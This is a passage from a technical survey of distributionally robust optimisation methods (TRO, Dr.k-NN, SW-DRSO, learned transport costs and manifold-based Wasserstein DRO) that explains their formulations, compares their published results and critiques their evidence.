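| REx | 57.22 | 86.89 | 1.616 | 1.194 | 0.357 |
| Group DRO | 43.22 | 79.59 | 1.684 | 1.356 | 0.433 |
| TRO, known graph | 67.56 | 89.19 | 1.466 | 1.177 | – |
| TRO, learned graph | 67.89 | 90.72 | 1.458 | 1.129 | 0.450 |

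TRO has the best average in every column. On DG-15, group DRO gave its highest weight to the training group furthest from the test groups, while TRO with the known graph gave more weight to three groups connected to the test groups. This fits the argument for the method, although the known graph includes the test groups' positions, which the baselines lack.

The learned graph doesn't have that advantage, but it still does slightly better than the known one each time. On DG-15 the difference is three of the 900 test points. The largest difference is in the north-to-south task, where the error falls from 1.177 to 1.129. *Improving Domain Generalization with Domain Relations* (2023) found the opposite with a different method, which combines separate predictors according to how closely their domains are related. With that method, learned relations alone did worse than no relations, and known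 and learned relations together did best. So TRO's results are only weak evidence that a learned graph is better in general.

It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from the graph. The released settings have $\lambda = 100$ for DG-15 and $\lambda = 0.001$ for DG-60. If Qiao and Peng used them for the published results, the two experiments tested nearly opposite methods. At $\lambda = 100$, the optimal weights stay within a few hundredths of the prior for losses of ordinary size, so with the learned graph the objective is close to ordinary training on a single group of 100 points. At $\lambda = 0.001$, the worst group gets all the weight if its loss is at least 0.002 higher than any other group's, whatever the prior. That makes the objective almost exactly group DRO, so an 11-point lead over group DRO may come more from the update rule than from the graph. At each step, the TRO code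 adds to the weights, while the group DRO code multiplies them.

The temperature data provide a more direct test. Fixing the weights at the centrality prior gave an error of 1.829 in the north-to-south task, much worse than ERM's 1.426. Qiao and Peng conclude that TRO's 1.129 comes from combining influential groups with worst-case ones. That may be right, but a penalty pulling the weights towards *any* fixed prior would also moderate group DRO, and they report no run with a uniform prior or a scrambled graph. TRO also did worse than REx on states next to the training region, with an error of 0.855 against 0.487. Its advantage was on the most distant states, with 1.604 against 2.266.

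The flood result comes from one held-out event, and Qiao and Peng don't report the spread across their three random seeds. They report that performance is stable over a wide range of $\lambda$, but they measured this on validation images from the training events.

TRO's gains are smaller on standard image benchmarks. On PACS, TRO averaged 86.5 per cent, ERM 85.7 and group DRO 84.1. *One-Step Generalization Ratio Guided Optimization for Domain Generalization* (2026) lists similar figures for ERM and group DRO, and 87.3 for a newer method. On wildlife photographs from four camera locations, TRO scored 49.0 per cent and ERM 47.2. On VLCS, a collection of four photo datasets, TRO and group DRO both scored 77.2 and ERM 77.4. Qiao and Peng suggest that the VLCS domains are so alike that all have the same centrality. If so, the VLCS result is the missing run with a uniform prior, and TRO did no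 better than group DRO in it.

### Noise between groups and minorities within them

A graph of groups needs fewer nodes, with 24 for the temperature tasks compared with 10,000 for GDRO's main regression. Learning the edges still involves affinities between individual points. A single bad label also matters much less. If one mislabelled point in a group of 100 has a loss of 3 and the others have a loss of 0.2, it raises the group's average by only 0.028. Even if the worst case puts all its weight on that group, the bad point gets one per cent of that weight.

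This protection disappears when a whole group's data is bad, for instance because one hospital's scanner is faulty. Group DRO would then concentrate on that hospital. TRO would give the hospital less weight if it had low centrality, but it would do the same to a genuine but unusual population. For example, the events with the least influence in the flood data were in Ghana and Cambodia, and Qiao and Peng suggest that these had unusual causes such as a collapsed dam. Giving them little weight makes sense if the next flood comes from heavy rain, but not if another dam fails.

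Reweighting groups cannot increase a minority's weight relative to the rest of its group, because the weights inside each group are fixed. A subgroup that makes up 2 per cent of every domain also makes up 2 per cent of every mixture of domains. Suppose 5 per cent of one domain has a loss of 2 and the rest has a loss of 0.2. The domain's average loss is 0.29, so group DRO would instead prioritise a domain with a uniform loss of 0.35. With suitable edges, GDRO could move weight towards the high-loss 5 per cent.

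Sagawa and colleagues report that group DRO can keep its worst-group accuracy high even when the group labels do not exactly match the real subgroups. The labels must still separate the failing examples from the rest to some extent. Finer groups make that more likely, but each has fewer points, so a single bad label has more effect.

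## Neighbours measured inside a trained encoder

TRO takes features from an ordinary trained network and fixes its graph before robust training begins. Dr.k-NN and SW-DRSO measure distances in the embeddings of the network they are training, so their ambiguity sets change as the network learns. Dr.k-NN uses these distances to reweight individual examples, while SW-DRSO uses them to pick neighbours and mixes the neighbours' embeddings into new ones.

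### A separate ambiguity set for each class

*Distributionally Robust Weighted k-Nearest Neighbors* (Zhu, Xie and colleagues, NeurIPS 2022) presents Dr.k-NN, a classifier for tasks with few examples per class. The paper motivates it with three training pictures: a mop, a Komondor (a dog with a corded white coat) and a Komondor dressed as a mop. A new picture of a mop may be closest to the disguised dog, and a nearest-neighbour classifier would then get it wrong.

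Let $\xi^1, \dots, \xi^n$ be the embeddings of the training points. For each of the $M$ classes, the nominal distribution $\hat P_m$ puts equal weight on that class's own points, and the ambiguity set is

$$\mathcal{P}_m = \{P \text{ on } \{\xi^1, \dots, \xi^n\} : W(P, \hat P_m) \le \vartheta_m\}.$$

Here $W$ is the Wasserstein distance, which weights the mass moved by the Euclidean distance it travels between embeddings. A small radius $\vartheta_m$ keeps most moves short without a k-NN graph.

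$P$ can put weight on any training point, including points from other classes. If some of the mop class's weight moves onto the disguised dog, $P$ describes a world where mops sometimes look like that picture. GDRO can't produce this distribution by reweighting, because every point keeps its label. But $P$ still puts no weight on pictures outside the training set, so the ambiguity set does not cover a support shift.

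The classifier $\pi$ gives class $m$ a probability $\pi_m(\xi)$ at each point, and solves

$$\min_\pi\ \max_{P_1 \in \mathcal{P}_1, \dots, P_M \in \mathcal{P}_M}\ \sum_{m=1}^M \mathbb{E}_{P_m}[1 - \pi_m(\xi)].$$

The sum adds up the error rates of the classes, so a rare class counts as much as a common one. For fixed distributions, the best classifier picks the class with the most weight at each point. Its total error is $M - J$, where

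$$J = \sum_{i=1}^n \max_m P_m(\xi^i).$$

The worst case therefore minimises $J$, which makes the classes overlap as much as the radii allow. Zhu and colleagues prove that a finite convex program finds the resulting $P_1^*, \dots, P_M^*$, which statisticians call the least favourable distributions. The program uses an $n \times n$ table of possible moves for each class. These tables are small for 50 points but have 200 million entries in total for two classes and 10,000 points.

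Suppose two classes have one point each, a distance $d$ apart, and both radii are $\vartheta$. Moving a share $t$ of a class to the other point uses $td$ of the radius, so each class moves $t = \vartheta/d$, up to a half. With $d = 0.5$ and $\vartheta = 0.1$, each point then has 0.8 of its own class and 0.2 of the other, and the total error is 0.4. If the points are 0.2 apart, the two distributions become identical and no classifier can do better than guessing.

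### Turning the worst case into votes

The least favourable distributions serve as the weights on training samples. To classify a new point $\xi$, Dr.k-NN finds its $k$ nearest training points and gives each class the score

$$\tilde p_m(\xi) = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{i \in N_k(\xi)} P_m^*(\xi^i),$$

where $N_k(\xi)$ is the set of those neighbours. The class with the highest score wins. Each neighbour thus has one weight for every class, whereas in ordinary k-NN it votes only for its own.

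Zhu and colleagues prove that no classifier has a lower worst-case error than the best weighted k-NN classifier. Their proof uses $k = 1$, where the reweighting has little effect. If another class has more weight at a training point than the point's own class, the surplus can return to where it came from without lowering the worst-case error. So there is always a worst case in which each point's own class has at least as much weight there as any other class. With $k = 1$, these weights can change the decision at a training point only through how the classifier breaks ties.

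The experiments use $k = 5$, more neighbours than the optimality proof covers. Moving weight among these five leaves the sum unchanged, so only weight that enters or leaves the neighbourhood affects the vote.

Zhu and colleagues also show that the method is equivalent to a form of regularisation, in that the minimax problem has the same optimal value as ordinary training plus a penalty of $\vartheta_m$ times the steepest slope of $\pi_m$ between training points. In the longer text of *Distributionally Robust k-Nearest Neighbors for Few-Shot Learning* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020), they bound the gap between training and test error for a robust 1-NN classifier. The bound is proportional to $1/\min_m \vartheta_m$, compared with $2/d$ for ordinary 1-NN with two classes, where $d$ is the smallest distance between points of different classes. The robust bound is therefore better only if the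 radius exceeds $d/2$, which in the two-point example is also the radius at which the worst case makes the classes identical. In larger datasets, the radius has more room to exceed $d/2$ before the classes become identical, because $d$ depends only on the closest pair.

### Training the encoder with the classifier

The encoder is a neural network with parameters $\theta$. Each training step draws small batches that contain every class, computes their embeddings and solves the convex program for the worst-case weights. It then differentiates $J$ through the program's solution and updates the encoder. The distances stay current because every step solves the program again.

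A good encoder should make $J$ large, since the worst-case error is $M - J$. In the two-point example, $J = 2 - 2\vartheta/d$, which rises as the points move apart. Yet the published paper writes the objective as minimising $J$ over $\theta$, which would pull the classes together. The 2020 pseudocode increases $J$, while that in a later version decreases it. A misprint seems likely, because an encoder trained to merge the classes would hardly produce the reported accuracies. Anyone reimplementing the method should check the sign.

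### Results with ten examples per class

The table gives test accuracies from Zhu and colleagues with ten training examples per class, or eight for the lung cancer data. PCA (principal component analysis) is a standard linear method for reducing the number of features. The few-shot column shows the best result among matching networks, prototypical networks and MetaOptNet. The next column uses Dr.k-NN's embeddings but weights the neighbours' votes equally.

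| Dataset and number of classes | PCA and k-NN | Best few-shot network | Dr.k-NN's embedding, plain k-NN | Dr.k-NN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits, 2 | 0.872 | 0.843 | 0.798 | 0.959 |
| MNIST digits, 5 | 0.678 | 0.790 | 0.551 | 0.831 |
| mini ImageNet photos, 2 | 0.667 | 0.741 | 0.742 | 0.786 |
| mini ImageNet photos, 5 | 0.277 | 0.363 | 0.486 | 0.358 |
| CIFAR-10 photos, 2 | 0.711 | 0.713 | 0.691 | 0.728 |
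| CIFAR-10 photos, 5 | 0.270 | 0.298 | 0.494 | 0.311 |
| Omniglot characters, 2 | 0.638 | 0.836 | 0.751 | 0.850 |
| Omniglot characters, 5 | 0.358 | 0.532 | 0.495 | 0.580 |
| Lung cancer records, 3 | 0.647 | 0.644 | 0.691 | 0.704 |
| COVID-19 scans, 2 | 0.719 | 0.744 | 0.710 | 0.752 |

The last two columns use the same encoder, so the difference between them is the effect of the worst-case weights. On MNIST, the weights raise accuracy by 16 points with two classes and 28 with five. On the five-class photo tasks, they reduce accuracy by 13 and 18 points. Zhu and colleagues write that Dr.k-NN beats the other methods on all datasets, but their table contradicts this.

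The two exceptions look odd, though, because plain k-NN beats every other method there by at least 12 points, and its accuracy is almost the same with five examples per class as with ten. These entries may be wrong. If they are right, the encoder did very well on those tasks and the robust weights lowered the accuracy.

Some of the other leads are too small to mean much. The lung cancer data cover 32 patients, 24 used for training and eight for testing. Over ten repetitions, Dr.k-NN's lead over plain k-NN amounts to about one more correct prediction in 80. On the COVID-19 scans the lead is 0.008, and Zhu and colleagues say only that their 95 per cent confidence intervals are smaller than 0.08.

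The encoder was also very small, with a single convolutional layer, and the few-shot networks used the same encoder. On MNIST, plain k-NN did worse with this learned embedding than with PCA. The results are therefore better evidence about the weights than about what a strong encoder would add.

### Mixing the embeddings of neighbouring sets

Some inputs are unordered sets, such as the points on a scanned chair or the members of an online group. In *Distributionally Robust Set Representation Learning Under Inference-Time Element Corruption*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) study encoders that turn each set into one embedding. They assume that the training sets are clean but that some elements are missing, wrong or extra when the model is in use. Their method is sliced-Wasserstein distributionally robust set optimisation (SW-DRSO).

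The sliced-Wasserstein distance compares two sets through their shadows on a line. On a line, the cheapest transport matches the smallest value with the smallest, the next with the next, and so on. For example, {0, 1, 2} and {0, 1, 8} differ only in the last pair. The mean squared gap is $36/3 = 12$, and the distance is its root, about 3.5. For elements with many coordinates, the method projects both sets onto many random directions $\omega$ and averages the squared distances:

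$$SW^2(S, S') = \mathbb{E}_\omega\big[W_2^2(\omega^\top S,\ \omega^\top S')\big].$$

Here $W_2$ is the Wasserstein distance with squared gaps. The ambiguity set around a training set $S$ contains every set within a radius $\rho$:

$$\Gamma(S) = \{S' : SW(S, S') \le \rho\}.$$

Chen and colleagues call the ambiguity set a region, to avoid confusion with the training examples, which are also sets. Each example has its own region, so none can move further than $\rho$, unlike in an ordinary Wasserstein ball.

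The encoder projects the elements onto $R$ directions, sorts each projection and takes $H$ evenly spaced values from it. It then joins all $RH$ values into one vector and divides by $\sqrt{RH}$. The Euclidean distance between two such vectors estimates the sliced-Wasserstein distance. The elements can first pass through a trainable network, which makes $\rho$ a distance between learned features.

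Searching $\Gamma(S)$ directly would mean trying vast numbers of corrupted sets. Chen and colleagues instead take weighted mixtures of the embeddings $v_{S_k}$ of $K$ neighbouring training sets:

$$\bar v_S(\lambda) = \sum_{k=1}^K \lambda_k v_{S_k}, \qquad \lambda_k \ge 0, \quad \sum_k \lambda_k = 1.$$

With $g$ for the predictor that sits on top of the encoder and $y$ for the label of $S$, training minimises the average over $S$ of

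$$\ell(g(v_S), y) + \alpha \max_\lambda\ \ell(g(\bar v_S(\lambda)), y).$$

Each training step runs as follows.

1. Draw a minibatch and compute its embeddings with the current encoder.
2. For each set, take the $K$ nearest sets in the minibatch, or all those within distance $\rho$ if there are fewer.
3. Start with equal weights $\lambda_k = 1/K$. For $T$ rounds, take a gradient step on $\lambda$ that raises the loss, then project back to weights that are non-negative and sum to one.
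4. Hold the weights fixed and update the encoder and predictor by gradient descent.

With the published settings, the weights may stay nearly equal in step 3. For ranking similar sets, $\rho = 0.1$, $K = 4$, $T = 2$ and the step size is 0.1. Any two neighbours are at most 0.2 apart, so one step changes the difference between their weights by at most 0.02 times the slope of the loss. The slope would have to be at least 25 to put all the weight on one neighbour in two steps. If it is smaller, the "worst" mixture is closer to a plain average of the neighbours.

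### How much of the region the mixtures cover

Chen and colleagues prove that the mixtures lie inside the region, but not that they cover it. If every neighbour's embedding is within $\rho$ of $v_S$, any weighted average of them is too. For the mixtures to cover the region, every corrupted set in $\Gamma(S)$ would need an embedding equal or close to one of the mixtures. Four neighbours span at most three dimensions, while the embeddings in the ranking task have 4,096 entries, so most ways of corrupting a set will move its embedding in a direction that the mixtures don't include.

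Even the proof that the mixtures stay inside has a gap, because it assumes that some set has the mixed embedding. For example, suppose one set contains the opposite corners (0, 0) and (1, 1) of a unit square, and another contains (0, 1) and (1, 0). Both sets have 0 and 1 as their horizontal and vertical coordinates, and so does an equal mixture of their embeddings. Any set with those coordinates contains only corners of the square, whose coordinates add up to 0, 1 or 2. But along the diagonal, the mixture corresponds to sums of 0.5 and 1.5, so no set has this embedding.

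The gap is harmless if there are no more directions than coordinates. Three of the four tasks use 32 directions for elements with 128 coordinates, so a matching set of feature vectors always exists, although the encoder measures only those 32 directions. The point-cloud task uses 256 directions, so a matching set may not exist.

The worst mixture has at least as high a loss as the worst single neighbour, because a single neighbour is also a mixture. If the loss changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, the difference is at most $2L\rho$. By the same argument, the true worst-case loss in the region exceeds the loss on the worst mixture by at most $2L\rho$. But the true worst-case loss exceeds the loss on the clean set by at most $L\rho$, since the clean set is at the centre of the region. So these bounds give no reason to prefer mixtures to ordinary training.

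The mixtures may also have the wrong label. Chen and colleagues assume that corruption preserves a set's label, but the printed algorithm chooses neighbours by distance alone, then trains the predictor to give the label of $S$ to a mixture that may consist of sets from other classes. The satellite-image task has 45 classes and uses $K = 16$, so a randomly sampled minibatch would need about 720 images for each image to have 16 others of its own class on average. The radius removes distant neighbours, but Chen and colleagues do not report how many of the remaining ones share the label of $S$.

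### Results on damaged sets

Chen and colleagues trained on clean sets and tested on clean, mildly damaged and severely damaged ones. Severe damage affects about 40 per cent of the elements or image area. The table compares SW-DRSO with PSWE, the earlier method that supplied SW-DRSO's encoder but lacks the robust term. The scores, all in per cent, are recall among the top ten results for the two social networks, accuracy for the point clouds and satellite images, and area under the ROC curve for the keyword tasks.

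| | Clean, PSWE | Clean, SW-DRSO | Severe, PSWE | Severe, SW-DRSO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveJournal, similar sets | 72.26 | 75.64 | 70.55 | 73.25 |
| Friendster, similar sets | 77.82 | 78.44 | 76.90 | 77.53 |
| ModelNet40, point clouds | 84.51 | 86.32 | 69.65 | 69.99 |
| LDA-1k, topic keywords | 74.04 | 76.05 | 65.71 | 70.45 |
| LDA-3k, topic keywords | 87.48 | 90.71 | 89.33 | 90.88 |
| LDA-5k, topic keywords | 85.56 | 88.45 | 82.15 | 86.62 |
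| NWPU-RESISC45, satellite images | 57.76 | 60.33 | 31.43 | 31.89 |

SW-DRSO does better in every row, but in four of the seven the gain is larger on clean sets than on severely damaged ones, which is not what one would expect from protection against damage. On the point clouds, the gain is 1.8 points on clean data and 0.3 on severely damaged data, where the standard deviation over five runs is 2.8. The mixtures may help mainly as a general regulariser. The validation data also contained the same kinds of damage as the test data, so tuning used information about the shift.

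The LiveJournal experiments suggest that the robust term helps mainly because its mixtures are local. Overall recall fell from 74.86 to 72.58 without the term, and to 72.92 when random sets from the minibatch replaced the neighbours. Using the worst single neighbour instead of a mixture lowered recall only to 74.45, and choosing the neighbours with other distance measures gave between 74.09 and 74.72. On severely damaged sets, a version based on KL divergence scored 73.87, better than SW-DRSO's 73.25.

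### Which shifts an encoder leaves out

A frozen encoder keeps the distances fixed throughout training, so the ambiguity set stays the same and the usual guarantee applies to it. But the set also depends on which features the encoder leaves out or overweights. For example, an encoder might represent a photo of a bird by two numbers, $\pm a$ for waterbird or landbird and $\pm b$ for a water or land background. Changing the type of bird moves the embedding by $2a$, and changing the background moves it by $2b$.

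Suppose most waterbirds in the training data are on water, but many will be on land after a future shift. In this example, Dr.k-NN's ambiguity set for the waterbird class has a radius of 0.2. The table shows how much of the class's weight can make each move if that move uses the whole radius.

| Encoder | Waterbirds move to land | Waterbirds take the place of landbirds on water |
|---|---|---|
| Emphasises background ($a = 0.1$, $b = 1$) | 10% | 100% |
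| Emphasises the bird ($a = 1$, $b = 0.1$) | 100% | 10% |

With the first encoder, the set leaves out most of the shift that will occur, and it also allows the worst case to turn every waterbird into a landbird, which no classifier could handle. A larger radius would not fix this, because it makes the second problem worse. A small transport ball covers large changes in features to which the encoder gives little weight, but only small changes in features it weights heavily. An encoder that relies on a spurious feature therefore produces an ambiguity set that hardly tests that reliance.

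A k-NN graph built from the first encoder would connect waterbirds on land mainly to landbirds on land, so the roughness term could suppress them as if they were mislabelled. An encoder that cleanly separates every combination of bird and background causes a different problem for GDRO, because the rare group may then form its own component of the graph.

### When the encoder can change the worst case

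Training the encoder with the robust objective might correct such distances. A graph built beforehand would then go out of date, because points that were neighbours at the start may end up far apart. Recomputing the distances avoids this but makes the ambiguity set depend on the parameters:

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{Q \in \mathcal{P}(\theta)}\ \mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(\theta, z)].$$

Training can now lower the objective by making better predictions or by changing $\mathcal{P}(\theta)$ so that it contains fewer difficult distributions. The final value is still an upper bound on the loss for distributions in the final set, but that set may no longer contain the shift the modeller meant it to cover.

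In Dr.k-NN, the encoder can lower the worst-case error by stretching distances. Multiplying every embedding by ten has the same effect as dividing the radius by ten. The worst-case error then falls, even though the order of the neighbours does not change and a plain k-NN vote would give the same answers. Cross-validation sets $\vartheta_m$ but not the scale of the embeddings. Giving all embeddings a standard length, or setting the radius as a fraction of the typical distance between points, would stop the encoder from lowering the error this way.

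In SW-DRSO, stretching the embedding space leaves fewer neighbours within $\rho$ and so fewer mixtures. Shrinking all distances equally has little effect once $K$ neighbours are inside the radius, since the predictor can become steeper to compensate. Pulling neighbours together while keeping the classes apart weakens the worst case, because the mixtures then nearly coincide with the clean embedding and the robust loss is close to the ordinary one. This is good if the embeddings of damaged sets move in as well, but the encoder is never trained on damaged sets, so clean neighbours could merge while damaged versions stay far away.

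Uniformly scaling the embeddings doesn't change an unweighted k-NN graph, because each point keeps the same nearest neighbours. An encoder could still weaken a method like GDRO by isolating a group with high losses. Ordinary gradient descent doesn't directly encourage this, because the choice of neighbours is discrete and has no gradient, but it could happen as a side effect.

Other work on learned ambiguity sets deals with the same incentive. If training minimised the worst-case loss over the radius as well as the model, the radius would shrink to zero, because shrinking the set can never increase the worst-case loss. In *Learning Predictive Ambiguity Sets for Decision-Focused Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Guo (2026) trains a network to predict the radius, and optionally the distance measure, for each situation. The training objective combines the loss of the final decision with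 a penalty on the set's size and a term that calibrates the radius. On portfolios of 20 large US stocks, the learned radii recovered most of the performance of a strong fixed radius and were less conservative.

In *Loss-aware distributionally robust optimization via trainable optimal transport ambiguity sets*, Ohnemus, Fochesato and colleagues (2025) use two nested problems instead. The inner one finds the robust decision for a given shape of the ambiguity set, and the outer one adjusts the shape to improve that decision. They prove that their algorithm converges to a critical point and test it on portfolios and linear regression. Both studies show ways to control the incentive, but neither uses nearest neighbours in the embeddings of a deep encoder, so they don't establish how strong the incentive is in Dr.k-NN or SW-DRSO.

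### Frozen graphs, updated graphs and other encoders

A limited search found no experiment that trains the same neighbour-based DRO method with both a frozen and an updated graph. The closest measurements come from methods that do not optimise for a worst case. *Graph Grounded Cross Attention Transformer Neural Network* (2026) predicts sequences of events in business and hospital processes, using a graph of activities instead of a k-NN graph. It compares four graph encoders: one stays frozen, one starts training after five epochs, one after ten, and one trains from the beginning. The embeddings moved substantially in the three trained versions, but validation accuracy was similar for all four.

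On six classification datasets, *Adaptive kNN graph model* (2026) compares a fixed neighbour graph with one that adapts the number of neighbours and their weights to the data. The adaptive graph was more accurate overall, but the difference narrowed where the classes were easy to separate, and a fixed graph was often enough in those cases. The encoder did not change, so the experiment doesn't test whether it helps to update the graph as the embeddings change. The results suggest that updating may matter less when the initial embeddings already suit the task. They don't show how worst-case training affects a minority group, and average accuracy could easily hide that effect.

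SW-DRSO avoids a stale graph by finding new neighbours in every minibatch, but a minibatch contains few of a set's nearest neighbours in the full training data. The LiveJournal training data contain about 770,000 sets, so the fourth-nearest set in a random minibatch of 256 would typically be around the 12,000th-nearest overall. A graph over all the data would include much closer neighbours, but it would need rebuilding as the encoder changed.

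Chen and colleagues tested the choice of encoder directly by combining the robust objective with two other set encoders, FSPool and FSW (Fourier sliced-Wasserstein), and measuring overall recall among the top ten results. FSPool sorts each feature across the set, and FSW is another embedding based on the sliced-Wasserstein distance. The table adds each encoder's score under ordinary training, taken from their LiveJournal results. The robust scores appear to come from the same dataset.

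| Encoder | Ordinary training | Robust objective | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| FSPool | 67.75 | 67.81 | 0.06 |
| FSW | 64.19 | 68.45 | 4.26 |
| SW-DRSO's own | 72.58 | 74.86 | 2.28 |

Chen and colleagues conclude from the robust scores that their objective benefits from an encoder with matching geometry. The scores alone are poor evidence for this, because SW-DRSO's own encoder already led the other two by at least 4.8 points under ordinary training. The gains over ordinary training give the conclusion some support, since the two encoders based on the sliced-Wasserstein distance gained 4.26 and 2.28 points, while FSPool gained almost nothing. But with only three encoders and one dataset, the difference could have another cause.

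## Allowing new points that stay near the data

GDRO and the other reweighting methods cannot put weight on an input that is missing from the training sample. A standard Wasserstein ball allows this, but it also lets mass move to places where no data occur. Two papers from 2017 propose intermediate approaches. One learns the transport cost, and the other allows mass to move only to inputs that someone has observed. Manifold-based Wasserstein DRO, from 2025, creates new inputs by moving training images along the manifold.

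### Learning what each move should cost

Blanchet, Kang and colleagues (2017), in *Data-Driven Optimal Transport Cost Selection for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, replace the fixed distance in the Wasserstein ball with a cost fitted to the data:

$$c_\Lambda\big((x,y),(x',y')\big) = \begin{cases}(x-x')^\top \Lambda\,(x-x') & \text{if } y = y',\\ \infty & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The matrix $\Lambda$ sets the cost of moving in each direction, and the infinite cost of changing a label keeps every label fixed. The ambiguity set contains every distribution we can reach by moving the training data at an average cost of at most $\delta$. A transport cost does not have to be a metric. For example, *Knowledge-Guided Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) uses several costs, none of which is a metric.

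To choose $\Lambda$, Blanchet and colleagues collect pairs of nearest neighbours. Pairs with the same label go into a set $\mathcal{M}$ and pairs with different labels into a set $\mathcal{N}$. The matrix then solves

$$\min_{\Lambda \succeq 0}\ \sum_{\mathcal{M}} (x_i-x_j)^\top\Lambda(x_i-x_j) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{\mathcal{N}} (x_i-x_j)^\top\Lambda(x_i-x_j) \ge 1 .$$

Directions in which the label tends to change become expensive, and directions that have little to do with the label become cheap.

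Their main theorem shows what this does to a linear model with coefficients $\beta$. The square root of the worst-case squared error equals

$$\sqrt{\frac1n \sum_i (y_i - x_i^\top\beta)^2} \;+\; \sqrt{\delta}\,\sqrt{\beta^\top\Lambda^{-1}\beta}\, ,$$

so the learned cost becomes a penalty that treats features differently. Suppose that $\Lambda$ is diagonal with entries 4 and 0.25. A coefficient of 1 then adds $0.5\sqrt\delta$ on the first feature and $2\sqrt\delta$ on the second. The worst case can easily change the second feature, so the model learns to rely on it less. A similar result holds for logistic regression.

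Blanchet and colleagues motivate the method with data on a curved manifold, where a cost close to geodesic distance would keep most moves on the curve. But their cost uses the same matrix $\Lambda$ everywhere. On a circle, the tangent is horizontal at the top and vertical at the sides, so no single matrix can penalise moves off the circle more than moves along it in both places. They also describe a version that first transforms the inputs non-linearly, which lets the cost vary with location to some extent.

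The fitting problem does not specifically penalise moves off the manifold either. If all the data lie on a flat sheet, no two points differ in the direction perpendicular to it, so the fit leaves the cost in that direction undetermined. A more basic flaw is that the printed problem minimises a linear function of $\Lambda$ under a single linear constraint, so the solution generally has rank one and gives movement zero cost in every direction but one. The theorem requires a positive cost in all directions, so the experiments presumably used some variant.

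### Moving only to inputs that someone has observed

Unlabelled data are often plentiful, and they show where inputs occur. Blanchet and Kang (2017), in *Semi-supervised Learning Based on Distributionally Robust Optimization*, use them as the only new places to which the worst case may move mass. Let $\mathcal{X}_N$ contain the $n$ labelled examples and two copies of each unlabelled input, one with each possible label. The method solves

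$$\min_\beta\ \max_{P \text{ on } \mathcal{X}_N,\; D_c(P,\hat P)\le\delta}\ \mathbb{E}_P[\ell(\beta, z)],$$

where $D_c$ is the least average cost of turning $\hat P$ into $P$. They show that this equals

$$\min_{\beta,\ \lambda\ge0}\ \lambda\delta + \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \max_{u\in\mathcal{X}_N}\big[\ell(\beta,u) - \lambda\, c(u,z_i)\big].$$

Each labelled example moves to the candidate with the highest loss after subtracting $\lambda$ times the transport cost. Suppose an example has a loss of 0.5, and two other candidates have losses of 1.2 and 2 at transport costs of 1 and 3. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the net values are 0.5, 0.7 and 0.5, so the example moves to the nearer candidate. With $\lambda = 0.3$, they are 0.5, 0.9 and 1.1, so it moves to the further one.

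Searching all the candidates at every step would be slow, so Blanchet and Kang replace the maximum with a smooth version and estimate its gradient from a random sample of candidates. The smoothing raises each maximum by at most $\epsilon\log|\mathcal{X}_N|$, where $\epsilon$ is a constant that the user can make small.

Their method builds no neighbour graph, which they see as a significant advantage. However, they suggest that a graph could help set the cost, making it high for moves away from the manifold the graph traces. Mass can land only on observed inputs, so such a cost would mainly discourage jumps across a gap. With straight-line distance, an unlabelled point on a different branch of the manifold can have a lower cost than one further along the same branch. They did not test using a graph this way.

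Their theorem concerns how large $\delta$ must be. They ask for a ball that, with a chosen confidence, contains some distribution for which the true coefficients are the best fit. In linear regression with squared distance as the cost, and with unlabelled data growing in proportion to labelled data, this radius shrinks like $1/n$ in one or two dimensions and like

$$n^{-\frac12-\frac{3}{2d+2}}$$

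in $d \ge 3$ dimensions. With ten dimensions, ten times as much data makes the radius about 4.3 times smaller. Without the restriction to observed inputs, it would become ten times smaller. Blanchet and Kang expect the dimension of the manifold to take the place of $d$ if the data lie on one, but their formal assumptions require data spread over the whole space.

Both papers tested logistic regression on small datasets, with 200 random splits each. They report identical results for the L1-penalised baseline, so the table puts their test accuracies side by side. The last column gives the accuracy of the better of two earlier semi-supervised methods.

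| Dataset (labelled examples) | L1 penalty | Learned cost | Learned cost, quadratic features | Unlabelled candidates | Best earlier semi-supervised method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer (40) | 0.929 | 0.954 | 0.955 | 0.956 | 0.955 |
| QSAR (80) | 0.646 | 0.733 | 0.736 | 0.734 | 0.731 |
| Magic (30) | 0.665 | 0.727 | 0.730 | 0.733 | 0.721 |
| MiniBooNE (30) | 0.717 | 0.714 | 0.716 | 0.710 | 0.708 |
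| Spambase (150) | 0.811 | 0.887 | 0.889 | 0.892 | 0.883 |

The two approaches clearly beat the L1 penalty on four datasets, and by almost the same amount. This is surprising because they restrict the worst case in such different ways, and it suggests that much of the gain comes from something other than those restrictions. Part of the reason may be a weak baseline, since logistic regression on QSAR scored 0.701 without any penalty and 0.646 with a penalty chosen by cross-validation. The gap between the two approaches and the earlier semi-supervised methods is much smaller, at most 0.012.

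None of these experiments involved a shift. The unlabelled inputs came from the same random splits as the rest of the data. The method would cover a support shift only if the unlabelled data included examples from the new distribution.

### A ball of moves along the manifold

Huang and Ding presented manifold-based Wasserstein DRO (MWDRO) for image classification at ICLR in 2025. They assume that images lie on a manifold $M$ in pixel space and measure transport by the squared geodesic distance $d_g^2$:

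$$W_g^2(Q,\hat P) = \inf_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{(q,p)\sim\pi}\big[d_g^2(q,p)\big], \qquad \mathcal{P} = \{Q \text{ on } M : W_g(Q,\hat P)\le\delta\}.$$

This set can contain an image that nobody has ever taken, as long as it lies on $M$.

Searching over all such distributions directly is impossible, so they use the dual problem. Take any price $\nu \ge 0$ and any $Q$ in the set, and let $\pi$ be the cheapest plan that moves $\hat P$ to $Q$. Its average squared distance is at most $\delta^2$, and therefore

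$$\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell] \;\le\; \nu\delta^2 + \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[\ell(\theta,q) - \nu d_g^2(q,p)\big] \;\le\; \nu\delta^2 + \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \sup_{q\in M}\big[\ell(\theta,q) - \nu d_g^2(q,p_i)\big].$$

The second inequality holds because no plan can do better than sending each training point $p_i$ to its own best destination. A theorem of Gao and Kleywegt for general metric spaces shows that the right side equals the worst-case loss at the best $\nu$. *Optimal Transport for Machine Learners* (2025) describes the dual of ordinary Wasserstein DRO in the same way, as an average loss that replaces each sample with its worst penalised perturbation.

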